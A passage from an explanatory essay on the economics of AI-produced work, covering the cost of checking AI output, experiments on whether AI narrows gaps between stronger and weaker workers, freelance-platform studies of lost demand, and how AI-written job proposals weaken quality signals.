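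The cost of checking has no such trend behind it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what a job costs if a professional tries AI once, checks the result and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough:

M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the price of the AI output, R the cost of checking it, w the share of outputs that are good enough, and H the cost of doing the job by hand. H averaged $361, for almost seven hours' work, and R averaged $86, for 109 minutes. The first two rows of the table use their figures. The last two extend the calculation to GPT-5.5's score and to a perfect model, and assume the output is free.

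| Share good enough | AI output | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | $0.07 | $86 | $316 | $402 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | $0.76 | $86 | $220 | $307 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5's score) | $0 | $86 | $55 | $141 |
| 100% | $0 | $86 | $0 | $86 |

With GPT-4o, trying AI first cost more than not using it. GPT-5's output was 474 times cheaper than the professional's, but the whole job became only 1.18 times cheaper. Even a perfect model would make the job only about four times cheaper if someone still checked everything. Another reader of the Roodman and Bye article called the cost of checking "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than the price of AI output.

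The calculation is unfair to AI in two ways. It assumes that a professional gets nothing from a failed draft, and it ignores that employers and clients check human work too. But it favors AI by leaving out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing work was labeled catastrophic.

Buyers might hand the checking to AI as well. The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge would notice only by opening the model. AI critics are more useful during the work, and the Center got better results when a second agent reviewed each draft and the first one revised it.

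### Why the floor is lower for a dosage leaflet

When mistakes do little harm, a buyer can check the text quickly or not at all. Let c be the extra cost to the buyer of using AI text rather than a professional's: prompting, checking, correcting, and the expected loss from errors that nobody catches. The free text is then worth va − c, where v is again the value of a point of quality and a is the AI's score. Text of quality a − c/v without these extra costs would be worth the same, so we can call a − c/v the effective floor.

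The table uses invented figures to compare a company blog post with a translated leaflet on drug dosage. In both cases AI scores 60, with a 1 in 100 chance that a serious error slips through. That error costs $200 in the blog post and $50,000 in the leaflet.

| | Blog post | Dosage leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a point of quality | $2 | $25 |
| Prompting | $5 | $25 |
| Extra checking | $10 | $300 |
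| Correcting | $3 | $175 |
| Expected loss from remaining errors | $2 | $500 |
| Total extra cost | $20 | $1,000 |
| The same in points of quality | 10 | 40 |
| Effective floor | 50 | 20 |

A point of quality is worth 12.5 times as much to the drug company, so each dollar of extra cost lowers the effective floor by fewer points. But the company's extra costs are 50 times as high, so the floor drops by 40 points, compared with 10 for the blog post. A contract or a court filing would be more like the leaflet. A professional who scores 80 could charge up to $60 for the blog post and $1,500 for the leaflet, compared with $40 and $500 if AI text had no extra costs.

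High checking and liability costs protect translators whom clients trust to get the text right, but not weak ones. A translator who scores 45 is below the floor for blog posts and appears to be well above it for leaflets. But if the company has to check and correct that translator's leaflet as thoroughly as the AI text, and bears the same risk of a serious error, the AI text has no extra cost by comparison. The floor for that translator is then back at 60, and the company won't pay for the work.

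The furniture firm is somewhere in between because it has to get the load limits right. It can't check the German itself, so it could pay a translator to post-edit the page, or publish it unchecked if it believes the German is good enough.

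## Does using AI make workers' output more alike?

If the furniture firm hires a translator for its German page, the translator will probably use AI too. A good translator's page might then be hardly better than a mediocre one's. Researchers have tested this by giving AI to some workers and not to others. In most of these experiments, the weaker workers gained the most.

### Three early experiments

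Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. The participants included marketers, grant writers and managers. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

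Access to ChatGPT cut the average time people took by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points and finished about ten minutes sooner. People with high grades saved about as much time, but their grades stayed the same. Without ChatGPT, someone who scored a point higher than a colleague on the first task scored 0.41 points higher on the second, on average. With it, the lead shrank to 0.14 points.

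In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant, built on the older model GPT-3, that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. The fifth of agents who ranked lowest on an index of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction resolved 36% more, while the top fifth resolved about as many as before and did slightly worse on quality.

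The assistant's developer had given extra weight to the best agents' chats when training it. Its suggestions therefore gave weaker agents the methods of stronger ones, but offered the stronger agents little that was new. Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

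*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 people at the Boston Consulting Group doing realistic consulting tasks, some of whom used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023. About half of the 758 planned the launch of a new shoe in 18 steps. Those with AI completed 12% more steps and worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

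The study ranked consultants by their score on a first task without AI. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps — But Does That Mean It Reduces Inequality?* reports that the 2023 version of the paper found quality gains of 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half. But the comparison in the published paper covers only consultants who had AI. Some of the lower half probably did worse than usual on the first task and would have caught up a little even without AI.

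The consultants' scores also didn't move closer together overall. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with AI, and 0.52 with AI and a short course on writing prompts. That was about 10%, 11% and 9% of the average score, so the quality of their work was about as unequal as before, even though the lower half gained on the upper half. One possible reason is that some consultants used GPT-4 much better than others, a skill the first task didn't measure.

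### Newer experiments

The AI in these three experiments dates from 2020 to 2023 and was far weaker than the models that now match professionals on most GDPval tasks. Newer papers don't always test much newer AI, because experiments take a long time to publish. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on an assistant that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tried out in January and February 2024. The assistant, built on Alibaba's own Qwen models, suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each customer's problem. Alibaba randomly gave it to about half of 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job.

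Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But it raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. Among agents with the assistant, the gap between the top and bottom fifths fell from 1.82 points to 0.87.

The narrowing was mainly in how customers felt about the service. Access to the assistant had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, probably because agents could still offer only the solutions that company rules allowed. Among the top fifth of agents, repeat contacts rose slightly. Ni and colleagues think the assistant led these agents to switch between chats more, which left customers waiting. These agents' replies did become slower, but the evidence that they spent more time in other chats is weaker.

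The top agents in both customer service studies did somewhat worse work with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a similar result from a law exam, in which AI greatly helped the weakest students but the strongest did worse. Part of the narrowing in these studies therefore comes from the best workers doing worse, so a client who hires one of them may get lower quality than expected.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, compared people with different levels of education rather than workers within one occupation. They gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Without AI, the more educated group did 0.548 standard deviations better. With AI, the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 0.139.

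Everyone then did another exercise without AI, and the more educated group was clearly ahead again. One of the researchers says in *Will AI Democratize Skills?*, a commentary on the experiment in The Bhutanese, that people without post-secondary education kept some of their gains. But for the most part, AI narrowed the gap only while people were using it.

### How AI changed illustrators' work

A finished text or picture doesn't show how much effort went into it. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, tracked quality while people worked. They recruited 219 professional and student artists, mostly through Chinese social media and art schools, and gave each up to 150 minutes per picture to draw two illustrations for passages from well-known novels.

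Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 51 artists again worked without AI, while the other 168 could use Tiamat, a program that makes images from written descriptions. Of those 168, 79% used it. The artists recorded themselves at work, and 146 of the recordings were usable. Expert judges, who didn't know which artists had used AI, scored the finished pictures and snapshots taken every 15 minutes. The artists were about 23 on average, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design, so this is mostly evidence about beginners.

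After 15 minutes with AI, artists' pictures averaged 53 points, a level that had taken them an hour without it. But after about an hour with AI, further work brought no measurable improvement, whereas pictures drawn by hand kept getting better for about two hours. Among artists who worked for the full 150 minutes, pictures made with and without AI no longer differed significantly in quality. Chen and colleagues explain that AI supplies a detailed picture almost at once. Its users then adjust details and try other ideas, which may not make the picture better, while artists working by hand are still adding detail in the second hour.

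Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes, and a large group of artists finished after about an hour. Artists were more likely to stop if the last 15 minutes had improved the picture only a little, and this tendency was about equally strong with and without AI. So, despite the paper's title, artists with AI seem to have cared as much about quality but much sooner reached the point where more work brought little improvement.

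Of the artists with access to AI, 77% spent less time on the second picture than on the first, and 36% produced a worse one. Most of those whose work got worse had also spent less time on it. The two pictures had different subjects, and roughly half of the artists would have done worse the second time if AI had made no difference, so AI did not necessarily harm the work of the 36%. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

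The evidence that AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak artists is suggestive at best. The quarter of artists who scored lowest on the first picture gained most, but the differences between quarters were not statistically significant. In the control group, artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with only 0.13 among AI users. With 51 people in the control group and about 130 AI users, that difference is only borderline statistically significant. The AI users had also chosen to use the tool, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways.

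A low correlation also doesn't show that the pictures became more equal in quality. Suppose five artists score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on one job, then get the same five scores in a random order on the next. The correlation is about zero, yet the best picture still scores twice as high as the worst. Something like this may have happened here, since AI reduced the share of poor pictures but also increased the share of very good ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI took over much of the drawing, so good technique mattered less and good ideas mattered more. If so, AI partly replaced a ranking by technique with a ranking by ideas.

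They also expect firms to aim either for the very best work or for work that is merely good enough, because the quality in between takes a lot of extra time for little improvement. The experiment had judges but no paying clients, so it can't show whether clients would stop buying work of middling quality.

### When AI helps stronger workers more

Dell'Acqua and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Otis and colleagues, in which small-business owners in Kenya received advice from generative AI. The stronger performers benefited, while the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed the advice. A chatbot can write a finished press release, but its advice to cut prices or start advertising is useful only to an owner who can tell whether it suits the business and then carry it out.

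The same AI can narrow or widen the gap between two people depending on how often it makes serious mistakes. Suppose a chatbot's translations score 70, or 10 if they contain a serious misreading. A weaker translator, who scores 50 without help, never notices the misreadings and always hands in the chatbot's version. A stronger translator, who scores 65 without help, notices every misreading and translates those pages without the chatbot. The table shows their average scores.

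| | Without AI | 20% of AI drafts flawed | 50% of AI drafts flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker translator | 50 | 58 | 40 |
| Stronger translator | 65 | 69 | 67.5 |
| Gap | 15 | 11 | 27.5 |

In this example, AI narrows the gap between the two translators only if fewer than about 27% of drafts are flawed. If half are flawed, the weaker translator would do better without AI, while the stronger one still gains a little, as in Kenya.

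Noticing the mistakes is hard even for highly selected professionals. The other half of the Boston consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers hid a crucial detail in interview notes that accompanied a spreadsheet, so that GPT-4 would probably get the task wrong. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with AI and only 60% of those who had also taken the short course on prompts. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard blames over-reliance on AI for these mistakes. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more persuasive, even when they were wrong.

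The course on prompts had improved the consultants' work on the shoe launch, so learning to get more out of AI is evidently different from learning when to distrust it. Broader training may help weaker users more. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) uses "AI interaction competence" to mean the ability to state a goal clearly, interpret the AI's answer and refine it. In its experiment, training and a structured way of working made people's results more equal without lowering the average.

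The effect also depends on the kind of problem. A reader of Lichtinger's article who had run a similar experiment pointed out that AI is more likely to be right about a well-defined problem, and that its answer is easier to check. In messier situations, people have to combine the AI's answer with what they already know. In that reader's experiment, weaker participants improved and stronger ones got worse, perhaps because the extra information got in their way.

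As models make fewer serious mistakes, more kinds of work should come to resemble the 20% column, where AI narrows the gap. But a tool that helps weaker workers more can still widen the gap if mainly stronger workers use it. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated agents used the assistant in 39% of their chats and the top ones in 18%. Across the economy, though, more educated workers are already more likely to use AI, according to The Bhutanese.

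### Why more equal work need not mean more equal pay

Most of the people who used ChatGPT in Noy and Zhang's experiment added very little to its text. A third of the group with access reported handing in its first answer unchanged. About half reported editing the text, but they spent an average of only 3.3 minutes on it. Their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. In the catalogue example, a client pays only for what a translator adds to the free version, and on average these writers added no quality. Their work became more alike largely because the same program had written it. A client who noticed this might pay them all equally little, or hire only the few who still do better than ChatGPT.

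People may have more to add to AI output in real jobs than they did in the study. The study's writing tasks were short and fairly generic, and needed no inside knowledge of a company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked enough information about their company or customers.

The effect on employees' pay depends on how the employer responds. At the software company, managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. If the targets stayed the same, the weaker agents' bonuses would catch up with those of the stronger ones. But the company could raise the targets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, and note that firms might respond by hiring more beginners or by developing AI that replaces agents.

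Lichtinger points out that everyone in these experiments does the same task, whereas juniors and seniors in a real profession mostly do different ones. At a law firm, a new associate drafts memos and a partner looks after clients. An experiment might find that AI helps associates write better memos, while the firm finds that it needs fewer associates. Participants can't lose their jobs to AI during an experiment, so this kind of loss never appears in the results. Lichtinger adds that the experiments leave out newcomers, whose competition could lower pay at the top, as in Autor and Thompson's theory. Zhang, who co-ran the writing experiment, told MIT News that predicting wages would take "pieces of evidence that aren't in our paper".

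Pay also depends on how buyers reward quality. Noy and Zhang paid most of their participants $1 for each grade point, so more equal grades meant more equal bonuses. Chen and colleagues instead held a contest in which, for each of the two pictures, eight prizewinners shared 30,000 yuan and everyone else got only the basic fee, however close the scores were. AI could change who won but couldn't make the prizes more equal. If AI made the winners less predictable, though, incomes would even out over a year of such contests, even if each contest stayed as unequal as before.

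## Which freelancers lost work and pay after ChatGPT?

Freelancers on platforms such as Upwork can lose real clients, unlike participants in an experiment, and the platforms keep public records of each freelancer's contracts, ratings and hourly rate. Most jobs are short, so a client can try a chatbot for the next writing task, and the effect shows up within months. The records show fairly clearly which kinds of work clients stopped buying, but it is less clear whether the best or the worst freelancers lost most of it.

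### The kinds of work clients stopped buying

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) compared a leading platform's job posts for writing and coding, which they consider prone to automation, with its posts for jobs that need more manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for the more manual jobs. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out.

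The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid better on average, but the average can rise without any client paying more for the same job. If clients offer ten blog posts at $50 each and ten reports at $500 each, the average job pays $275. If six of the blog posts disappear, the average rises to $371, although no writer earns more. Writers who lost the blog posts may now bid for the reports, and Demirci and colleagues found more competition among freelancers.

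Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, looked at narrower kinds of work. They sorted more than three million posts, dating from January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. With the help of the AI model GPT-4o, they then labelled each group:

- *Substitutable* work is work that a non-expert with a chatbot could do about as well as an expert.
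- *Complementary* work still needs an expert, but a chatbot at least halves the expert's time.
- *Unaffected* work is everything else.

Job posts for work that ChatGPT could replace, mostly writing and translation, fell by about 25% relative to unaffected work, mainly in jobs of up to three weeks. Demand dropped by 59% for writing "About us" pages, by 52% for writing about real estate and by 23% for translation involving Western European languages. An "About us" page is short and a client can judge it at a glance, so using a free version takes little extra work.

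The real fall may be larger than 25%. The group treated as unaffected includes graphic design and illustration, because the first version of ChatGPT couldn't make pictures. But Demirci and colleagues found that image generators reduced demand for this work too.

Demand for complementary work showed no clear change overall. Demand for machine learning rose by 24% and demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, while some other groups declined. Clients could say in a job post whether they wanted a novice, an intermediate or a veteran. In complementary work, posts for novices fell by about 15%, with no clear change for intermediates or veterans. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI has made companies' own junior staff more productive, so they now do the work that novice freelancers used to do.

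Experience gave no such protection in substitutable work. Posts for novices fell by about 17% and posts for veterans by about 26%, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Translators and web developers

Grouping writing and coding together may hide opposite effects. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) compared freelancers in 13 occupations with similar freelancers in construction design, where ChatGPT could be of little help. They used data from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, translators took on 9% fewer jobs and earned about 30% less than the comparison would predict. Web developers took on 6% more jobs and earned about 66% more.

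The gain for web developers is doubtful, because the same method produces even larger gains for photographers, who took on 24% more jobs and supposedly earned 177% more. ChatGPT can hardly have caused that. More likely, construction designers had a bad year, which would make every other occupation look good by comparison. Measured against photographers instead, translators would still do much worse than web developers, but both would have lost jobs, very roughly 27% for translators and 14% for developers.

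The earnings percentages are the least reliable because they come from logarithms, and in most months these freelancers earned nothing from their main line of work. On a logarithmic scale, going from nothing to $300 is an enormous change, so the percentages depend heavily on how many freelancers found any work.

Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which better AI helps freelancers at first and hurts them later. AI can do a share *a* of the work, which cuts the cost of a job to the freelancer from c to (1 − a)c. But as AI improves, more clients do without a freelancer. This lowers S(a), the highest price that anyone would still pay. With a fixed number of identical freelancers, the number of jobs each one does is proportional to

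S(a) − (1 − a)c

Suppose c is $100 and S(a) is 300 − 150a², in dollars. The expression equals $200 without AI, peaks at $217 when AI can do a third of the work, returns to $200 at two thirds and falls to $150 when AI can do everything. Each freelancer's workload therefore rises by 8% and then falls to 25% below where it started. Qiao and colleagues call the peak the inflection point, and they think ChatGPT had already passed it for translation but not for web development.

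If they are right, an occupation that has started losing work to AI shouldn't recover when AI improves again. They checked this with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and none of the 13 occupations went from losing work to gaining it. But only three had been losing work before the release. The change in job numbers after it was statistically significant at the 5% level in just three of the 13, one of which was photography.

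### Good freelancers were not protected

All the freelancers in that model are equally good. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) tested whether quality made a difference. They followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers up to April 2023 and compared writers, editors and proofreaders with people in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and its earnings by 5.2%. Designers, image editors and artists had almost identical losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

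The 2% looks small next to the fall in job posts partly because the sample includes many freelancers who had no work to lose. In a typical month, more than four in five started no job. The chance that a writer or editor started any job fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at roughly a tenth of its earlier level.

They had no direct measure of quality and used six stand-ins:

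- the number of past jobs on Upwork
- past earnings on Upwork
- the skill level that clients had asked for in those past jobs, from entry to expert
- Upwork's "Top Rated" badge
- the share of past jobs that counted as successful
- the hourly rate

Two outcomes (jobs and earnings) and two kinds of AI (text and image) bring the total to 24 comparisons. In 22 of them, estimated losses were larger for the better freelancers, and 14 of those differences are statistically significant. The other two comparisons are not significant. Among writers and editors without the badge, jobs fell by about 2% and earnings by 5%, compared with about 4% and 13% among those with it.

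Differences in past earnings mattered less. A writer who had earned ten times as much as another on Upwork lost about 1 percentage point more in jobs and 4 points more in income. (The paper's text gives effects about half this size for a 1% difference in past earnings, which is a misreading of the coefficients.) The number of past jobs made no clear difference for either kind of AI, nor did the badge or the hourly rate for image work.

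In their paper, Hui and colleagues call the larger losses among top freelancers "suggestive evidence", but *Is generative AI a job killer?*, their own summary of the study for Brookings, presents them as an established fact. The paper's cautious wording seems justified, because the results vary so much between measures.

The badge, success rate and hourly rate also date from April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so a freelancer who lost work may already have lost the badge. That would make losses among top freelancers look smaller than they were.

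High prices may explain part of the pattern. Hui and colleagues found that better freelancers charged more per job and did not cut their prices significantly after the AI tools came out. In the catalogue example, the best translator has to drop from $450 to $400 to compete with the free chatbot. One who keeps quoting $450 loses the job, even though the work is still worth paying for.

Weaker freelancers may also have used AI more, but the platform's records don't show who uses it. According to Teutloff and colleagues, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that freelancers who made AI part of their work attracted more jobs. But their clients can use the same tools. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, describes people working with AI that can also replace them, in a market with far more workers than jobs. AI can help one freelancer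 win a job from another while the total number of jobs shrinks.

Qiao and colleagues measured translators' experience by how many translation jobs they had done. Translators above the median took on about 14% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release, and those below it about 4% fewer. Experience may have stopped giving translators much of an advantage, or experienced translators may have expected demand to fall and moved to other work. Among web developers, experience made no difference.

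### Upwork contracts up to March 2026

These studies end in 2023, when chatbots were far weaker than they are now. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They wanted to know whether clients had begun to treat freelancers as interchangeable, as the theory of commoditization predicts. Their method has five steps:

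1. They divide what a client sees on a profile into four blocks. Self-presentation covers the title, description and skill tags. Credentials are education, past employment and portfolio. Reputation is the record of contracts, feedback and badges on Upwork. The last block is price, meaning the posted hourly rate.
2. A language model turns the text in each of the first three blocks into 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
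3. For each quarter, a statistical model uses the four blocks to predict how many contracts each freelancer wins. The prediction for any one freelancer comes from a model fitted to other people's data. It accounts for about a third of the variation.
4. They calculate how far each block raises or lowers a freelancer's predicted demand.
5. They compare how demand and these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in categories with high and low AI exposure. Translation has the highest exposure, and audio production and graphic design have none.

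In the fourth step, a block's contribution depends on what the model already includes. Suppose a good reputation alone adds four contracts to a translator's prediction, a low price alone adds one, and together they add seven. Reputation adds four if it goes in first and six if it goes in second, so its average contribution is five. Price adds one or three, for an average of two. This average over all possible orders is the *Shapley value*, and the values always add up to the total, here seven contracts.

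After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three profile blocks fell by 7.8% in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one, while price's contribution rose by 1.1%. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as clients giving less weight to skills and more to price. But the profile text also shows a freelancer's occupation. If demand for translation falls, the word "translator" predicts fewer contracts, and the profile's contribution falls even if clients choose between translators as before.

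Their other test is more informative because it compares stronger and weaker freelancers directly. They split freelancers into halves twice, once by how much the three profile blocks had raised predicted demand for them before ChatGPT, and once by hourly rate. They then measured whether the top half's lead in contracts shrank more in exposed categories than in unexposed ones.

| Change in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
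|---|---|---|
| Demand (contracts per freelancer) | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of freelancers with high hourly rates | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

The effects grew over time. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers, which suggests that clients had not started to see a high price as a sign of quality. But the price cut-offs apply to the whole platform, so a translator counts as expensive only if they charge more than the median freelancer across all types of work.

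### Could the narrowing be misleading?

The gap between freelancers can appear to narrow in these figures even when they all lose the same share of their work. Because many freelancers have no contracts in a given quarter, Siddiq and Zhang add one to everyone's count before taking the logarithm. Suppose one translator averages nine contracts a quarter and another averages one, and both lose 14%. The first still gets nine times as much work as the second. But after adding one, the first translator's figure falls from 10 to 8.74, or 12.6%, while the second's falls from 2 to 1.86, or 7%. The measured lead shrinks by 6%, more than half of the 10.3% in the table. Average measured demand falls by about 10%, much as it did on Upwork.

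How much this matters depends on the actual mix of busy and idle freelancers. It should matter less for hourly rates, because expensive freelancers already had a smaller lead in contracts. Hui and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues transformed their job counts in similar ways, so their comparisons have the same weakness. All three studies are good evidence that strong freelancers lost work, but weaker evidence that they lost a larger share of their work than weak freelancers did.

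Luck is another possible explanation. A freelancer's profile strength correlates closely with past demand (0.71), and people who had an unusually good 2022 would tend to fall back anyway. The comparison with unexposed categories removes this effect if luck affects all categories equally. Good luck should also wear off within a year or so, but the lead of strong profiles shrank most in the final year. The split by hourly rate is almost unrelated to the split by profile strength, so the same luck can't easily explain both.

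More seriously, the study omits freelancers who closed their accounts before Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026. It still includes those who kept their accounts but stopped getting work, with zero contracts. Suppose 50 weaker translators each had one contract a quarter, and 20 of them lost all their work and closed their accounts. The group lost 40% of its contracts, but the data would show no loss because they include only the 30 who remained. If the stronger translators lost 20% of their contracts and kept their accounts, the data would show the gap between the two groups narrowing when it had widened.

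This could well have happened. According to the research survey in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), falling demand led some freelancers to withdraw from a platform. Hui and colleagues also don't cover closed accounts, but they collected their data only five months after ChatGPT's release, when fewer freelancers would have left. They still found no sign that doing better work protected freelancers from losing jobs or pay.

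The 2026 study also leaves out newcomers, since it includes only people who had a contract in 2022. If beginners using AI have taken work from established translators, the beginners' contracts aren't in the data.

The profiles and hourly rates come from a single 2026 snapshot. A translator who cut their rate in 2024 and then found more work would appear to have always charged the lower rate, which would exaggerate the shift towards cheaper freelancers. The error probably isn't large. The 2026 rates correlate strongly (0.85) with what the same people earned per hour before ChatGPT, and one person's rate typically varies by about $8 over time, compared with $46 between people. But those checks cover only hourly contracts, 39% of the total.

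The exposure scores also miss some of what AI can do, because they measure only what a language model could do on its own. Graphic design scores zero, even though image generators came out before ChatGPT. Most software development scores only about 0.05, but clients can now use AI agents that write whole programs. The "unexposed" freelancers may therefore have lost work to AI too, which would make the estimated fall in demand too small.

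Siddiq and Zhang checked how easily chance could produce their results by shuffling the exposure scores among Upwork's 102 job subcategories 2,000 times. For the final year, 17% of the shuffles produced a change in the lead of strong profiles at least as large as the real one, and 12% did so for hourly rates. Neither result is convincing alone. Only 0.5% of the shuffles produced changes this large in both measures and in the right direction, but that figure overstates the evidence, because even two unrelated and fairly weak results would rarely coincide. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine separate tests, gives a probability of roughly 3%.

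Finally, the number of contracts doesn't measure pay, since one contract can be worth $20 and another $5,000. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, so strong freelancers could be taking fewer contracts for the same income. Their lead in contracts can therefore shrink without their lead in pay shrinking. Hui and colleagues measured earnings, though only for the first few months, and found that the better freelancers mostly seem to have lost more.

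### Evidence of losses at the bottom

Some research finds the heaviest losses among weaker freelancers. Teutloff and colleagues describe a study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan of designers on a crowdsourcing platform who faced competition from image-generating AI. Lower-tier designers left, while more capable ones moved to complex work that the AI couldn't do. This is close to elimination of the lower tier, and a later snapshot of profiles would not include the designers who left.

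del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, found only mild evidence of falling demand for novices in online records such as job posts. Newer studies based on surveys, administrative data or platforms' payment records showed larger falls, in work where AI complements people. Payment records should include people who later closed their accounts, which may be one reason for the difference.

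The kind of work probably matters too. When a client can get a usable "About us" page for free, novices and veterans both lose the job. On a software project that still needs an expert, AI may replace only the junior person who would have written the routine code. Experience is also an imperfect measure of skill, since a beginner may be excellent and someone with 200 past jobs may be mediocre. Demand for novices can therefore fall while the freelancers whom clients rate most highly also lose work or pay.

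## Can good workers still show buyers that they are better?

In the catalogue example, the furniture firm knew how good each translator was. A real client has to guess before hiring, using *quality signals* such as ratings, credentials or a proposal written for the job. If AI makes these signals worthless, a good translator can lose a job even though their work is still better and the client would have paid more for it.

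### Signals and lemons

Suppose the firm advertises the job of translating its catalogue online. A good translator's work is worth $400 more to the firm than the free version, and a weaker translator's is worth $100 more. Nobody at the firm reads German well enough to tell good translations from weaker ones, but some proposals discuss load limits and ask how to handle the names of the benches. A good translator can write a tailored proposal like this in a few minutes, which costs them $3 in time. A weaker one has to work out what matters in a furniture catalogue, which costs $20.

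Suppose a tailored proposal has a 1 in 20 chance of winning a $400 job, and a generic one has no chance. A good translator could earn $300 elsewhere in the same time, so winning the job is worth an extra $100 to them, and a 1 in 20 chance of winning it is worth $5. Tailoring the proposal costs them $3, so they do it. A weaker translator would do the job for as little as $80, so winning it is worth an extra $320 to them, and the chance is worth $16. Tailoring the proposal costs them $20, so they don't do it. Because only good translators tailor their proposals, the firm can trust a tailored proposal as a sign of a good translator.

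The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973, with education as his main example. Employers can learn something about a person's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one.

With a chatbot, writing a tailored proposal takes no effort, so everyone sends one. If half the applicants are good, the firm can expect $250 worth of work from an applicant picked at random and won't pay more than that. Good translators then take the $300 they can earn elsewhere. Once the firm realizes that only weaker ones still apply, it will pay at most $100. George Akerlof described this kind of market collapse in 1970, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car and the owners of good cars refuse to sell.

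### What happened to proposals on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of loss in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. Employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so even a little extra information is valuable. The data cover 61,000 jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

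To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model answer nine questions about each proposal and give 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions were about how well the proposal fitted the job, such as whether the freelancer understood its goal. These counted double, but scored zero if the proposal was almost identical to another one by the same person. The other four covered general qualities such as correct English and relevant experience. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

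Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. Scores were more spread out than before, so the drop did not happen because all proposals had begun to look the same. Instead, employers learned less from the differences between them.

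Employers had good reason to give tailoring less weight. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and those with better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted the rating. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with it, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring.

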